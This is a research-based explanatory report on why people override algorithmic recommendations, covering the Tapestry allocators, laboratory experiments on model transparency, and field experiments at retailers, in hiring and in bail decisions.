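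The experiment is good evidence that being watched can make people override more, but weaker evidence about who responds this way. In an exploratory analysis, the whole effect came from the roughly 80 participants who were not white, which is a small group to generalize from. Almog also did not compare a model that people understood with one that they didn't. Image concerns could explain the Tapestry result only if following the simple model looked worse than following the black box. That is plausible, because accepting a sophisticated model that colleagues had helped to build might look like good teamwork.

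Accountability is another concern, because the person who decides can face real consequences. Almog cites work by Alex Albright suggesting that algorithmic recommendations may give judges some cover when they make visible mistakes. A black box may give an allocator better cover than a simple model. If a store runs out of scarves, an allocator who followed a machine-learning system has a defence that sounds reasonable, but one who followed a three-week average may be asked why they didn't notice that winter was coming. Weave's developers agreed among themselves that allocators' decisions could reasonably explain any inventory problem in a store, so allocators there had some reason to worry about blame.

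The simple model ignored promotions and holidays, so allocators may also have been right that it left something out. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* cites earlier research showing that users may depart from an algorithm when they think it ignores relevant costs or information. One of Weave's allocators made a similar argument, telling the developers that if the forecasts were perfect, "you wouldn't need us anymore".

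Someone can be right about what a model leaves out and still make the decision worse by overruling it. Suppose a simple model recommends 4 handbags for a holiday week when customers will want 6. An allocator who remembers the holiday and sends 12 has increased the error from 2 to 6. The allocators at Tapestry, whose overrides did harm, may likewise have had good reasons but made adjustments that were much too large.

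These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should reduce overrides of the simple model | Where overrides should be most common |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident troubleshooting | Making people test their story about the inputs before they act on it | Surprising recommendations with one odd-looking input |
| Confidence in one's own judgement | Showing people their own record | Wherever people rate their own skill highly, with either model |
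| Image concerns | Keeping each person's use of the model private | Decisions that colleagues or managers will review |
| Accountability | Not blaming people for errors they make by following the model | Decisions where a mistake would be obvious, such as a likely stockout |
| A real omission | Adding the missing information to the model | Weeks when the missing information matters |

A retailer could check the last column against its existing records, although the results would be suggestive at best. During holiday weeks, for example, managers also pay more attention and stockouts cost more. Changing one thing at a time for randomly chosen allocators would give much clearer answers.

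### Separating felt understanding from real understanding

To test overconfident troubleshooting properly, researchers would need to vary how well people think they understand a model separately from how well they actually understand it. All participants should use the same model, receive the same recommendations and read the same account of who built it.

One group could read an extra paragraph that sounds explanatory but contains nothing useful, for example that the model "combines recent sales patterns to produce a balanced estimate". This might raise their felt understanding without changing their real understanding. Another group could practise predicting the model's output from its inputs and see the correct answer each time, which should improve their real understanding. A third could write out exactly how the model reaches its number, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did for locks.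 If they find they can't, their felt understanding should fall.

The researchers would then have to check that these changes worked. They can measure felt understanding by asking people to rate how well they understand the model from 1 to 7, and real understanding by asking them what the model would recommend for ten new stores. Someone who gives a rating of 6 but gets only three stores right understands the model less well than they think.

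For a model as simple as a moving average, nearly everyone might get all ten right, and the test would miss the illusion about demand. So participants should also forecast sales and say how confident they are. When they override the model, they should predict something the researchers can check later, such as "this store will sell fewer than 5 scarves next week". An allocator who is 90% sure of such predictions but right half the time is overconfident about shoppers, even if they understand the model well.

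If a feeling of understanding causes harmful overrides, allocators should make more of them after reading the empty paragraph and fewer after trying and failing to explain the model. If allocators are instead responding sensibly to what the model leaves out, neither should make much difference. Telling them that the model doesn't account for holidays should then increase overrides only in holiday weeks.

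*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) provides some evidence on the value of real understanding. Participants made hiring decisions with the help of an algorithm and answered questions about how it generated its recommendations. Of the 961 participants, 585 answered every question correctly. They did as well as the other 376 when both groups used a plain predictive algorithm. Three other designs were more complex and required people to judge when a recommendation was wrong, using their own knowledge of the applicant. Only the participants who had answered every question correctly did better with these designs than with the plain one.

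People who pass such a test may simply be more careful, since understanding was not randomly assigned. But more careful people should also have done better with the plain algorithm, and those who passed did not, so it is more likely that understanding itself helped. The result also suggests that the danger at Tapestry, if the interviews are right, came from allocators thinking they knew more than they did. The people of most interest are therefore those who say they understand the algorithm and then fail the test. To find them, researchers would only need to ask people to rate their own understanding before the test.

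## Do controlled experiments show that seeing how a model works makes people follow it less?

In most controlled experiments, people who can see how a model works follow it about as closely as people who can't. In a few, they follow it less, and these matter for Tapestry because users could trace the models' calculations step by step, as they can with Tapestry's three-week average.

Unlike Tapestry, laboratory researchers can give everyone the same recommendations and change only what people see of the model.

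### Clear models and their mistakes

For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues registered their hypotheses and then ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants. Participants predicted apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some saw a model that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group saw the multipliers, and the other half saw only the predictions. Both models gave the same prediction for every ordinary apartment in the test.

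In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see how the two-fact model worked guessed its predictions best, so they understood it better. But they followed it neither more nor less closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by copying the model.

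The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, as much as for 350 extra square feet, so its price was far too high. People who could see the multipliers corrected this mistake less than people who could not. This was the opposite of the error at Tapestry, where allocators overruled a model they could understand when they should have left it alone.

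A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave nearly the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there was a model, so the researchers could calculate weight on advice. That weight did not differ clearly between the two-fact model with visible workings and the eight-fact black box. This time, people who saw the workings corrected the mistakes as well as anyone else.

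Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people in the earlier experiments had been too busy with the numbers on the screen to notice the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the model's workings again corrected it less when there was no warning, but this difference essentially disappeared when there was one.

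A pilot for the third experiment exposed a problem with weight on advice. People who could see the two-fact model's multipliers made first estimates close to its predictions before seeing those predictions, probably because they had learned the multipliers from earlier apartments. Suppose someone would originally have guessed $800,000 for an apartment that the model prices at $1.2 million. After a few rounds with the model, they guess $1.1 million and keep that estimate when they see the prediction. Their weight on advice is zero, although the model has already moved their estimate three-quarters of the way to its prediction. The researchers avoided this problem by collecting all the first estimates before introducing the model. A company whose staff have used the same simple model for years can't do that, so an allocator who has learned the model's logic may appear to ignore it.

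One result from the first two experiments does show people following a transparent model less. People who saw all eight of the model's multipliers departed further from the predictions for ordinary apartments than everyone else did, and made larger errors. The researchers had not planned this analysis. The model was also the most complicated one shown, so it is a poor match for Tapestry's moving average.

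Participants received a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to be accurate, and most presumably knew little about the local property market. Still, users of the two-fact model did not depart from it more, even though they could see six facts about each apartment that it did not use. People evidently don't always overrule a model just because it leaves out information they can see.

### When the explanation disappoints

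Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues became interested in this question after building a tool that recommended stocks of spare parts for an equipment manufacturer (*The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, 2021). The company decided to show its planners how the tool worked because it expected that they would then follow it more closely. When the researchers asked 450 students about managerial decisions in general, 95% said they would want to know how an algorithm reached its advice.

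The researchers then gave 541 students in the same class a similar problem. In each of 15 rounds, the students chose which bicycle parts to carry to a repair without exceeding a weight limit. An algorithm scored each part by dividing its chance of being needed by its weight, and recommended a selection by taking the highest-scoring parts first. For example, a 3 kg part with a 12% chance of being needed scores 4, so it comes before a 10 kg part with a 20% chance, which scores 2. The recommendations were the best possible. Students who didn't know how the algorithm worked adopted them 77% of the time, compared with 69% for students who had read an explanation.

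The main experiment was closer to an allocator's job. For each of ten products, 509 online participants saw a chart of demand over the last ten periods and forecast demand in the next one. They then saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. Everyone saw the same forecasts from the algorithm, but one group learned only that an algorithm had made them. Another learned that the algorithm took the average of the ten periods. A third read about a neural network, including the calculations needed to reproduce its forecast.

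| | No explanation | Average explained | Neural network explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Average forecast error (units) | 111 | 135 | 107 |

People who knew that the algorithm took an average followed it less, and their errors were 21% larger than those of people who knew nothing about it. The algorithm's error was only 66 units, so every group lost accuracy by not following it more. Greater understanding can't be the whole reason people followed the algorithm less, because explaining the neural network also raised people's understanding, and they followed its advice more.

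Haubitz and colleagues argue that people expect an algorithm to be fairly sophisticated and are disappointed by an average. Participants who rated the method as too simple for the task gave its advice less weight, while those who rated it as too complex did not. However, participants gave these ratings after forecasting, so some might have justified ignoring the average by calling it too simple.

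*The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the paper, traces the lower weight on advice to decisions in which people ignored it completely. People who received no explanation did this in 23% of their decisions, compared with 42% for people who knew about the average. A small loss of confidence would not explain why many of them dismissed the advice outright.

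The published version also includes a second experiment, in which participants learned at the start that demand for each product fluctuated randomly around a constant level, which is a good reason to use an average. Without knowing this, someone may see three rising points at the end of a chart and think that the average has missed a trend. Participants who knew that the algorithm took an average followed it about as closely as those who knew nothing about it, and were about as accurate.

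This suggests an easy remedy, which is to explain both how a simple method works and why it suits the task. But the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers ran the two experiments sixteen months apart and did not randomly assign people to receive the extra information. A firm also can't honestly promise its staff that demand is constant. The first experiment excluded more than half of the people who reached the comprehension questions, for failing to answer them correctly at the first attempt, so the remaining participants were probably more careful than most.

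Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues had already found in *Keep It Mystic?* that explaining a simple but optimal forecasting algorithm made people use its advice less and made their final forecasts less accurate. The same group ran all of these experiments with similar tasks, so together they are weaker evidence than several independent confirmations would be.

### Explaining how and explaining why

Another research group, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, found a similar fall in an inventory task (*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*). Online participants ran an imaginary bread shop, and each day they ordered loaves before knowing how many customers would want.

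The most profitable order is usually different from average demand. Suppose that a loaf costs the shop $1 and sells for $4, and that unsold loaves are worthless (these prices are invented). Having one loaf too few loses $3 of profit, while having one too many loses $1. The shop should therefore order enough to meet all demand on this share of days:

(price − cost) / price = (4 − 1) / 4 = 75%

In the more uncertain version of the experiment, demand could be anywhere from 50 to 950 loaves, with every number equally likely. At the invented prices, the best order is 50 + 0.75 × 900 = 725 loaves. The shop then has bread left over on three days out of four, so a manager who judges each order by the next day's demand will usually think it was too large.

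Participants didn't know the range of demand, and the AI learned what to recommend from past sales. For 30 rounds, each person entered an order, saw the AI's recommendation, and chose one or the other. Different groups received different information:

| What participants learned about the AI | Rounds in which they followed it |
|---|---|
| General information only (black box) | 45.2% |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 46.5% |
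| How it calculates them, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both why and how | 35.7% |
| Its total profit so far, beside their own | 48.2% |

Explaining why the AI made its recommendations did not make people follow it less. The group that learned both why and how followed it 9.5 percentage points less often than the black-box group, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.015). The 5.3-point fall among people who learned only how it worked is much less certain. Altintas and colleagues report a p-value of 0.074, and a simple comparison of their published averages and spreads gives about 0.19.

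The researchers concluded from participants' comments that people who could reproduce the AI's calculation came to believe they could beat it. They call this "computational overconfidence". It closely resembles overconfident troubleshooting at Tapestry, and the evidence for both is people's own accounts of why they did something.

Participants were usually wrong to think they could do better than the AI. Only 52 of the 609 people in the analysis earned more than it did, and participants would have earned about 10% more on average by always following it. The experiment shows that explanations made people use a better adviser less, but it doesn't directly show how much money they lost as a result, because the researchers do not report profits for each explanation group.

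DeStefano and colleagues limited their claim to uncertain conditions, but the bread shop experiment doesn't clearly show that uncertainty strengthens the effect. Learning how the AI worked reduced its use by 10 points when demand was steady and by 4 points when demand varied widely. Learning both how and why it worked reduced use by 7 and 12 points, respectively. The differences between steady and varying demand could easily be due to chance. People followed the AI more often overall when demand was harder to predict, although they said they trusted it less.

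### Showing people the results

An employer can also tell staff how well a model performs without explaining how it works. In the bread shop, people who saw the AI's total profit beside their own rated their trust in it at 4.84 out of 7, compared with 4.09 in the black-box group. The share of rounds in which they followed it was only 3 percentage points higher, which could be chance. The researchers recruited this group in September 2022, four months after the others, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

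*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared feedback with explanations in two larger experiments. The 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's. Some saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions overall, some saw a chart of those that most influenced its prediction for that couple, and some saw neither. Half of each group also learned after each final prediction whether the couple had wanted a second date.

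Feedback raised the weight people gave to advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The four estimates of the charts' effect, one for each type of chart in each experiment, ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations. Only one was statistically clear, and the effect depended on how the researchers calculated the weight on advice. All four were positive, so these results don't suggest that an explanation made people follow the AI less. Neither type of chart clearly made people's predictions more accurate.

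The higher weight on advice after feedback doesn't always mean that people followed the AI more closely. Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of someone who predicts a 25% chance of a second date, sees the AI predict 50%, and moves to 75%. Their weight on advice is (75 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 2, although they are as far from the AI's prediction as before. Feedback raised the share of predictions that overshot the AI in this way from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from the AI from about 3% to 7%. Both changes help explain why feedback improved accuracy only slightly, and clearly in only one of the two experiments.

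People were also more likely to go against the AI after it had done worse than their own first guess. This fits the admissions studies by Dietvorst and his colleagues, but in those studies seeing a model perform reduced its use overall, while in the dating task feedback increased it. The type of forecast may be part of the reason. A model that predicts a student's exact percentile is nearly always visibly wrong, while one that gives a couple a 70% chance of meeting again looks right whenever they do. Feedback might therefore help most when a good model's errors are hard to see in any single case, or when people see totals, as in the bread shop. None of these experiments tested this by varying the type of forecast.

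### Letting people adjust the forecast

Control over the final number more reliably affects whether people accept a model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) ran three studies that paid people for accurate forecasts. Participants were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and did better as a result, even when they could make only very small changes. The studies didn't show participants how the algorithm worked, so they left open whether an explanation would have the same effect.

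*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested this by repeating the basic design with a new task and adding an explanation. The 280 people in the analysis forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Average demand was 190 bikes an hour, and participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by 80 bikes on average.

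The model was a generalized additive model, which calculates a separate contribution for each factor and adds them up:

prediction = baseline + effect of time + effect of weather + …

For example, the model might start at 190, add 120 for the evening rush and subtract 60 for rain, which makes 250. Half the participants saw charts showing how much each factor contributed across its whole range. The others weren't shown how the model worked.

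Some participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and forecasting alone. Others had the same choice, but could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes if they used it. In the first group, 51% chose the model, compared with 74% in the second. Among people who saw the charts, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who did not, but this difference was not statistically significant. Because only 180 people made the choice, the result is compatible with anything from the charts lowering use of the model by about 11 percentage points to raising it by about 18. A fall as large as the one in the bread shop is therefore still possible.

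The participants also saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model. People who chose the unchangeable version never had the chance to trace back and correct a surprising forecast. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about whether an explanation persuades people to adopt a model than about what they do with its recommendations afterwards.

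A third group received every forecast and could change it as much as they liked, the arrangement closest to Tapestry's. Their average error was 100 bikes, compared with 110 for people who could choose the slightly adjustable model and 128 for those offered the fixed one. The gap between 100 and 110 could be due to chance. All three groups did worse than the model's stated average error of 80, but Bohlen and colleagues found that 68 individuals beat the model, 67 of whom had access to its predictions.

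Tapestry's staff could overrule both models, so the freedom to adjust them can't explain why the staff treated them differently. Letting people adjust a model can improve results when they would otherwise refuse to use it, but more freedom is unlikely to help when they already use the model and make too many harmful changes.

### Where explanations have helped

Other researchers have found that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's advice. Ahn and colleagues cite two such studies, one by Gagan Bansal and colleagues and one by Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues on a system that supports clinical decisions. The Panigutti study had a small sample. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good, as the example of the apartment with three bathrooms shows.

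A better result would be for people to accept correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. Julian Senoner and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with factory workers who inspected electronic products for defects and radiologists who looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Both groups did better when the AI's answer came with a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced it than when they saw only the answer.

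An expert can check a heatmap against the case. If the AI reports a lesion but the heatmap highlights healthy tissue, the radiologist has a specific reason to reject the answer. Someone who doesn't know what a bathroom is worth can't check the multiplier for bathrooms this way. An allocator can't check a sales forecast this way either, because sales depend on what customers do later.

Expertise seems to matter too. According to Ahn and colleagues, Xinru Wang and Ming Yin tested four kinds of explanation and found that none helped people judge when to trust a model in a field they knew little about. Two helped modestly in a field people knew better. This could mean that most online experiments underestimate how much explanations help, because their participants are inexperienced. But Tapestry's allocators were experienced and still made harmful overrides, so expertise alone does not prevent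 them.

The explanations in these studies were mostly equations, charts, short descriptions and highlighted images. A chatbot can argue for its advice and answer objections, which may affect people quite differently.

### Does any experiment reproduce the Tapestry pattern?

The forecasting experiment by Haubitz and colleagues comes closest to showing this. People followed a simple model less when they knew how it worked, and made worse forecasts as a result. In the bread shop study, people also used the model less, but that this led to worse results can only be inferred. The apartment, dating and bicycle experiments showed neither effect.

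How carefully people examined the model does not explain this split. In the apartment experiments, the multipliers stayed on screen and people had to practise predicting the model's output, yet they followed it as closely as people followed the black box. The choice of measure doesn't explain it either, since weight on advice fell in the forecasting experiment but not in the third apartment experiment.

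What the explanations revealed about the models' sources of knowledge fits the results better:

| Experiment | Where the model's advice came from | Effect of explaining it on use |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts (Haubitz and colleagues) | Figures in front of the participants | Fell |
| Forecasting, average (Haubitz and colleagues) | Ten figures in front of the participants | Fell |
| Forecasting, neural network (Haubitz and colleagues) | Training on 100,000 simulated demand histories | Rose |
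| Bread shop (Altintas and colleagues) | Past sales in the participant's own shop | Fell, clearly so only with both explanations |
| Apartments (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Past sales of other apartments | No clear change for the simple model |
| Speed dating (Ahn and colleagues) | Records of other couples | No reliable change |
| Bicycles (Bohlen and colleagues) | Past rentals | No clear change |

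When people used the model less, the explanation had shown them that it relied on information they already had. In the other cases, the model had usually learned something from data participants had never seen, such as how much buyers pay for a bathroom. The hiring equation that Dargnies and her co-authors disclosed without clear effect fits this pattern, because participants could not have worked out its weights alone. Tapestry's moving average, which used only recent sales, fits it too.

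This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and one of them qualifies it. When participants knew that demand fluctuated around a constant level, learning about the average no longer put them off, even though the average still used only figures they could see. People may need some reason to think that a model can improve on their own judgement, such as better data or a method that obviously suits the task. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants, truthfully, that the average had beaten many other methods on thousands of past products. If the guess is right, that half should follow the average more, even though both halves see the same method and forecasts.

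People may follow a simple model less because it disappoints them or because they troubleshoot it overconfidently, and the overall fall doesn't show which explanation is right. The pattern of overrides might. A disappointed user should discount all of the model's advice, whereas a troubleshooter should mainly reject surprising recommendations that come with an odd-looking input. Everyone in the forecasting experiment saw the same ten demand histories, so the researchers could check whether explaining the average reduced its influence mostly for products with one unusually high or low period, or about equally for all ten.

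The two models at Tapestry also gave different advice, which may have mattered, and experiments with identical recommendations can't test this. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 1,011 people managed a virtual kitchen after its chef had left. An algorithm's tip was that the server should cook twice, which sounded wrong because the server was slow. Between 24% and 48% of people followed it, depending on the round, while 83–88% followed a tip from earlier players that the server should cook once. Both tips were equally short and clear, and neither came with an explanation of how it was reached. Among people who received the algorithm's tip, 19% reached the best possible result in the final round, compared with fewer than 1% of the others.

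How surprising the advice is can therefore affect adherence far more than any of the explanations did. This makes it more plausible that Tapestry's allocators overruled the simple model more often because it disagreed with them more.

Allocators may also have known the simple model better than the black box. According to Altintas and colleagues, Tapestry was replacing the simple model with the black box at the time, so staff had probably seen more of its mistakes. None of the laboratory participants had this kind of experience with a model, or colleagues who had helped to build one.

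## Do people who overrule algorithms at work make worse decisions?

People who overrule algorithms at work often make worse decisions on average, but while some overrides are costly mistakes, others earn a company a lot of money. The best evidence comes from companies that let staff overrule a system as usual, then ignored some of the overrides to see what would happen.

### Why a company's records can mislead

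As at Tapestry, people choose which recommendations to overrule, and they may mostly choose unusual cases that would have turned out badly anyway.

Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 products. It misses by an average of 1 unit for 80 ordinary products and 6 units for 20 unusual ones. Staff overrule it only on the unusual products, and their changes cut the average miss there by a third, from 6 units to 4. An analyst who compares overruled forecasts with accepted ones finds average misses of 4 and 1, and may wrongly conclude that overruling the model does harm. The same comparison can also make overruling look better than it is. If staff mostly change the forecasts for steady sellers, the overruled forecasts will have small misses even if the changes add nothing.

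Overrides are easier to judge in forecasting, because an analyst can wait for the sales figures and then score the model's forecast and the person's for the same product. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Forecasters who raised the system's number were more likely to make it worse, while those who lowered it usually improved it, especially if they lowered it a lot.

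This remedy works only if the company's choice of number doesn't affect the outcome. If a merchant takes a product off a store's shelves, nobody learns whether it would have sold.

A company can get round the problem by blocking overrides at random. Staff propose changes as they always do. In half of the cases, which the company picks by lot, it carries out the change, and in the other half it goes ahead with the algorithm's decision. Both halves contain the same mix of ordinary and unusual cases, so:

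effect of overruling = average result where the company honoured overrides − average result where it blocked them

In the invented example, the average miss would be about 4 where the company honoured the overrides and 6 where it blocked them, so this comparison gives the right answer. Staff should not know which overrides will count, because knowing may change the ones they propose.

### Changing the decision or changing the forecast

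Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report an experiment of this kind at a car parts retailer. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes how it worked. The retailer had a tool that flagged slow-selling parts for removal from its stores, using data such as local car registrations, the weather and each part's history. The merchants who chose the stock rejected more than half of these suggestions. For 12 months, the retailer followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others that it picked at random. The experiment covered more than 30,000 products.

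Stores that honoured merchants' overrides of the tool made 5.77% less profit. For products new to the market, though, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The tool had little sales history for a new part, while merchants had good private information from manufacturers, whom they talk to all the time. Manufacturers know early which parts are failing because dealers buy parts from them for repairs during a new car's warranty period.

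The overall loss depends heavily on how many new products a company sells. Suppose new parts brought in 10% of this retailer's profit (an invented figure). Overrides on all the other parts must then have reduced profit by about 9%:

0.10 × 23% + 0.90 × (−9%) ≈ −5.8%

Merchants' overrides lost money on average at a car-parts chain, but a retailer with equally skilled merchants would gain from overrides if it earned more than about 28% of its profit from new products. Fashion retailers bring in new products every season, so the chain's average loss is a poor guide to what their staff can contribute.

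A later experiment at an American car-parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which calculated how much to stock. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than when the algorithm ran without human intervention.

Kesavan and colleagues' *Web Appendix* ranks the 17,476 products in the experiment by how much gross margin each had earned in the previous year. The top tenth accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in profit from the merchants' adjustments, and the top fifth for nearly all of it. In some of the lower groups, the adjustments reduced profit. Merchants may have taken more care where more money was at stake. Among established products, they changed the forecasts for about four in five high and low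 earners alike, but made larger changes for the high earners.

Merchants who are right that a forecast is wrong can still change it by too much, like the allocator who sent 12 handbags for the holiday week. The appendix gives a way to check whether their changes helped across many products:

variance of error after review = variance of the algorithm's error + variance of the adjustments + 2 × covariance of the two

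The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Their adjustments reduce the variance only if this tendency outweighs the variation they add. At this retailer, the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and the covariance term removed about 4,130, so the merchants reduced the variance by nearly 1,770.

For established products, the average forecast error was almost the same with and without the merchants, but profit was higher with them. They seem to have improved the forecasts for the products that earned most and, if anything, worsened them for the rest. Profit rose because a better forecast is worth more for a product that earns more.

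One plausible reading of the two experiments is that people should correct a model's inputs and leave its output alone. A merchant who has heard that a part is failing early knows something about demand, but has no special knowledge of how to balance the cost of empty shelves against the cost of unsold stock. An inventory algorithm can do that balancing with the merchant's forecast. A larger share of new products doesn't explain the difference in results, since only 521 of the 17,476 products in the later experiment were new.

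But nobody assigned merchants at random to change inputs or outputs. The two experiments used different tools at different times, and the later one involved only 24 merchants, who may have been unusually good. A retailer could settle the question by letting the same merchants change the forecast for some randomly chosen products and the final decision for others.

### Predicting which overrides will do harm

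Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, uses an algorithm to set most of its prices. Each week the algorithm picks a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialize in one part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the discount, but only to lower the price further. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that managers overrode about 7% of daily prices, on products that brought in about 15% of revenue.

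In two experiments, the researchers randomly selected whole groups of similar products and blocked managers' discounts on them. A customer who finds one pair of boots at full price may buy a similar discounted pair instead. If discounts were blocked on only one of the two pairs, this switching would exaggerate the effect of blocking on sales.

Zalando did not want to risk losing money, so it began with the discounts that its forecasts rated worst. For each discount, its forecasting system had predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. The company took the half of the discounts whose margins were worst relative to the algorithm's, covering about 32,900 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection of them for 15 days. The managers did not know about the experiment. In a later 13-day experiment, covering about 650,000 products in eight countries,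 the company blocked discounts regardless of their predicted margins.

| Discounts that Zalando blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-day experiment, only those with poor predictions | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| 13-day experiment, all discounts | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| 13-day experiment, worse half by prediction | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| 13-day experiment, better half by prediction | −50% | −51% | −32% |

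Blocking the discounts with poor predictions made the company more money, even though it sold far fewer items. With the managers' discounts in place, some of these products made a profit and others made a loss, so their combined profit was close to zero. The 237% figure is therefore a modest gain measured against a very small base.

When Zalando blocked all of its managers' discounts, revenue from the affected products fell by more than a third, but profit did not clearly change. Blocking the better half of those discounts cut profit by about a third (last row), so they had been well worth making. The overall result averaged these valuable overrides with poor ones, so a company that looked only at that result would have concluded that its managers made little difference to profit.

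Zalando's own forecasts could pick out the good overrides by predicting when a manager's price would earn more, but the algorithm had not chosen those prices itself. Huelden and colleagues believe its safety limits were the reason. Zalando restricts how much the algorithm can change a price from one week to the next and how large a discount it can give, in case a forecast is badly wrong. Managers can go beyond these limits. On this account, an override works best when the forecasts support a larger discount and an experienced person agrees, and the manager's role is partly to permit that discount. The experiments did not test this explanation, so some of the benefit may instead have come from managers' knowledge of fashion trends.

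At least part of the harm came from managers setting the same discount for a product in every country, rather than from overconfident troubleshooting. They have too many products to set discounts country by country. If a winter coat is selling well in Sweden and badly in Spain, a manager who cuts the price by 40% everywhere fixes the problem in Spain but gives Swedish customers an unnecessary discount. Prices varied more between countries once Zalando blocked the managers' discounts. A manager who understood the pricing algorithm perfectly could still make this mistake.

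The two-week experiments were also too short to show how much blocking a discount would cost the company later. Blocking one leaves the company with more unsold clothes, which it may have to sell more cheaply at the end of the season.

### Comparing people who overrule often with people who rarely do

Most employers have never blocked overrides at random, but researchers can still learn something from their records by comparing people instead of decisions. If managers overrule a system only when they know better, those who overrule it more often should get better results than colleagues in similar circumstances.

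In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li used this reasoning to study 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. The firms had introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. People hired with the test's help stayed in the job about 25% longer. Managers could still hire whomever they liked.

The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went without a job. They divided this by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made:

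exception rate = exceptions made / most exceptions possible

Suppose four greens, two yellows and one red apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. That counts as three exceptions, because the yellow was hired ahead of three greens. The worst possible choice, the red and one yellow, would have made nine exceptions. Five would come from hiring the red ahead of four greens and the other yellow, and four from hiring the yellow ahead of four greens. The exception rate is therefore 3/9, or 33%. Dividing by the maximum adjusts for the fact that a manager with hardly any green applicants has little chance to make an exception.

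The average exception rate was 22%, and it varied a good deal among the 445 managers. A manager whose rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. This matters in jobs where the median worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first few weeks in paid training. In the firms that measured output, the extra exceptions didn't bring in more productive workers either.

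The study's weak point is that the researchers could see who was hired but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turns down an offer, a manager who then hires a yellow appears to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. They also looked at better-rated applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only about 4% longer than the yellows, a gap that could be due to chance. Managers therefore seem to have been wrong mostly when they departed furthest from the test's ratings.

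The missing information is harder to deal with in court. Judges in many American cities see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents a way to estimate these missing outcomes for one large city.

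They first separated leniency from skill. A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct, even if the judge ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does. So they compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 80%, the algorithm releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Judges had detained some of those low-risk defendants, so no one could observe whether they would have broken the rules if released. The researchers estimated this by comparing judges, who all saw similar people because the court assigned cases almost at random. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the low-risk group and 10% of those released break the rules, while another releases 90% and 11% break them. Extending the line suggests that 12% would break the rules if a judge released the whole group. The researchers made this kind of estimate from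 many judges and at many cut-off scores, and got similar results with several ways of drawing the line.

Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

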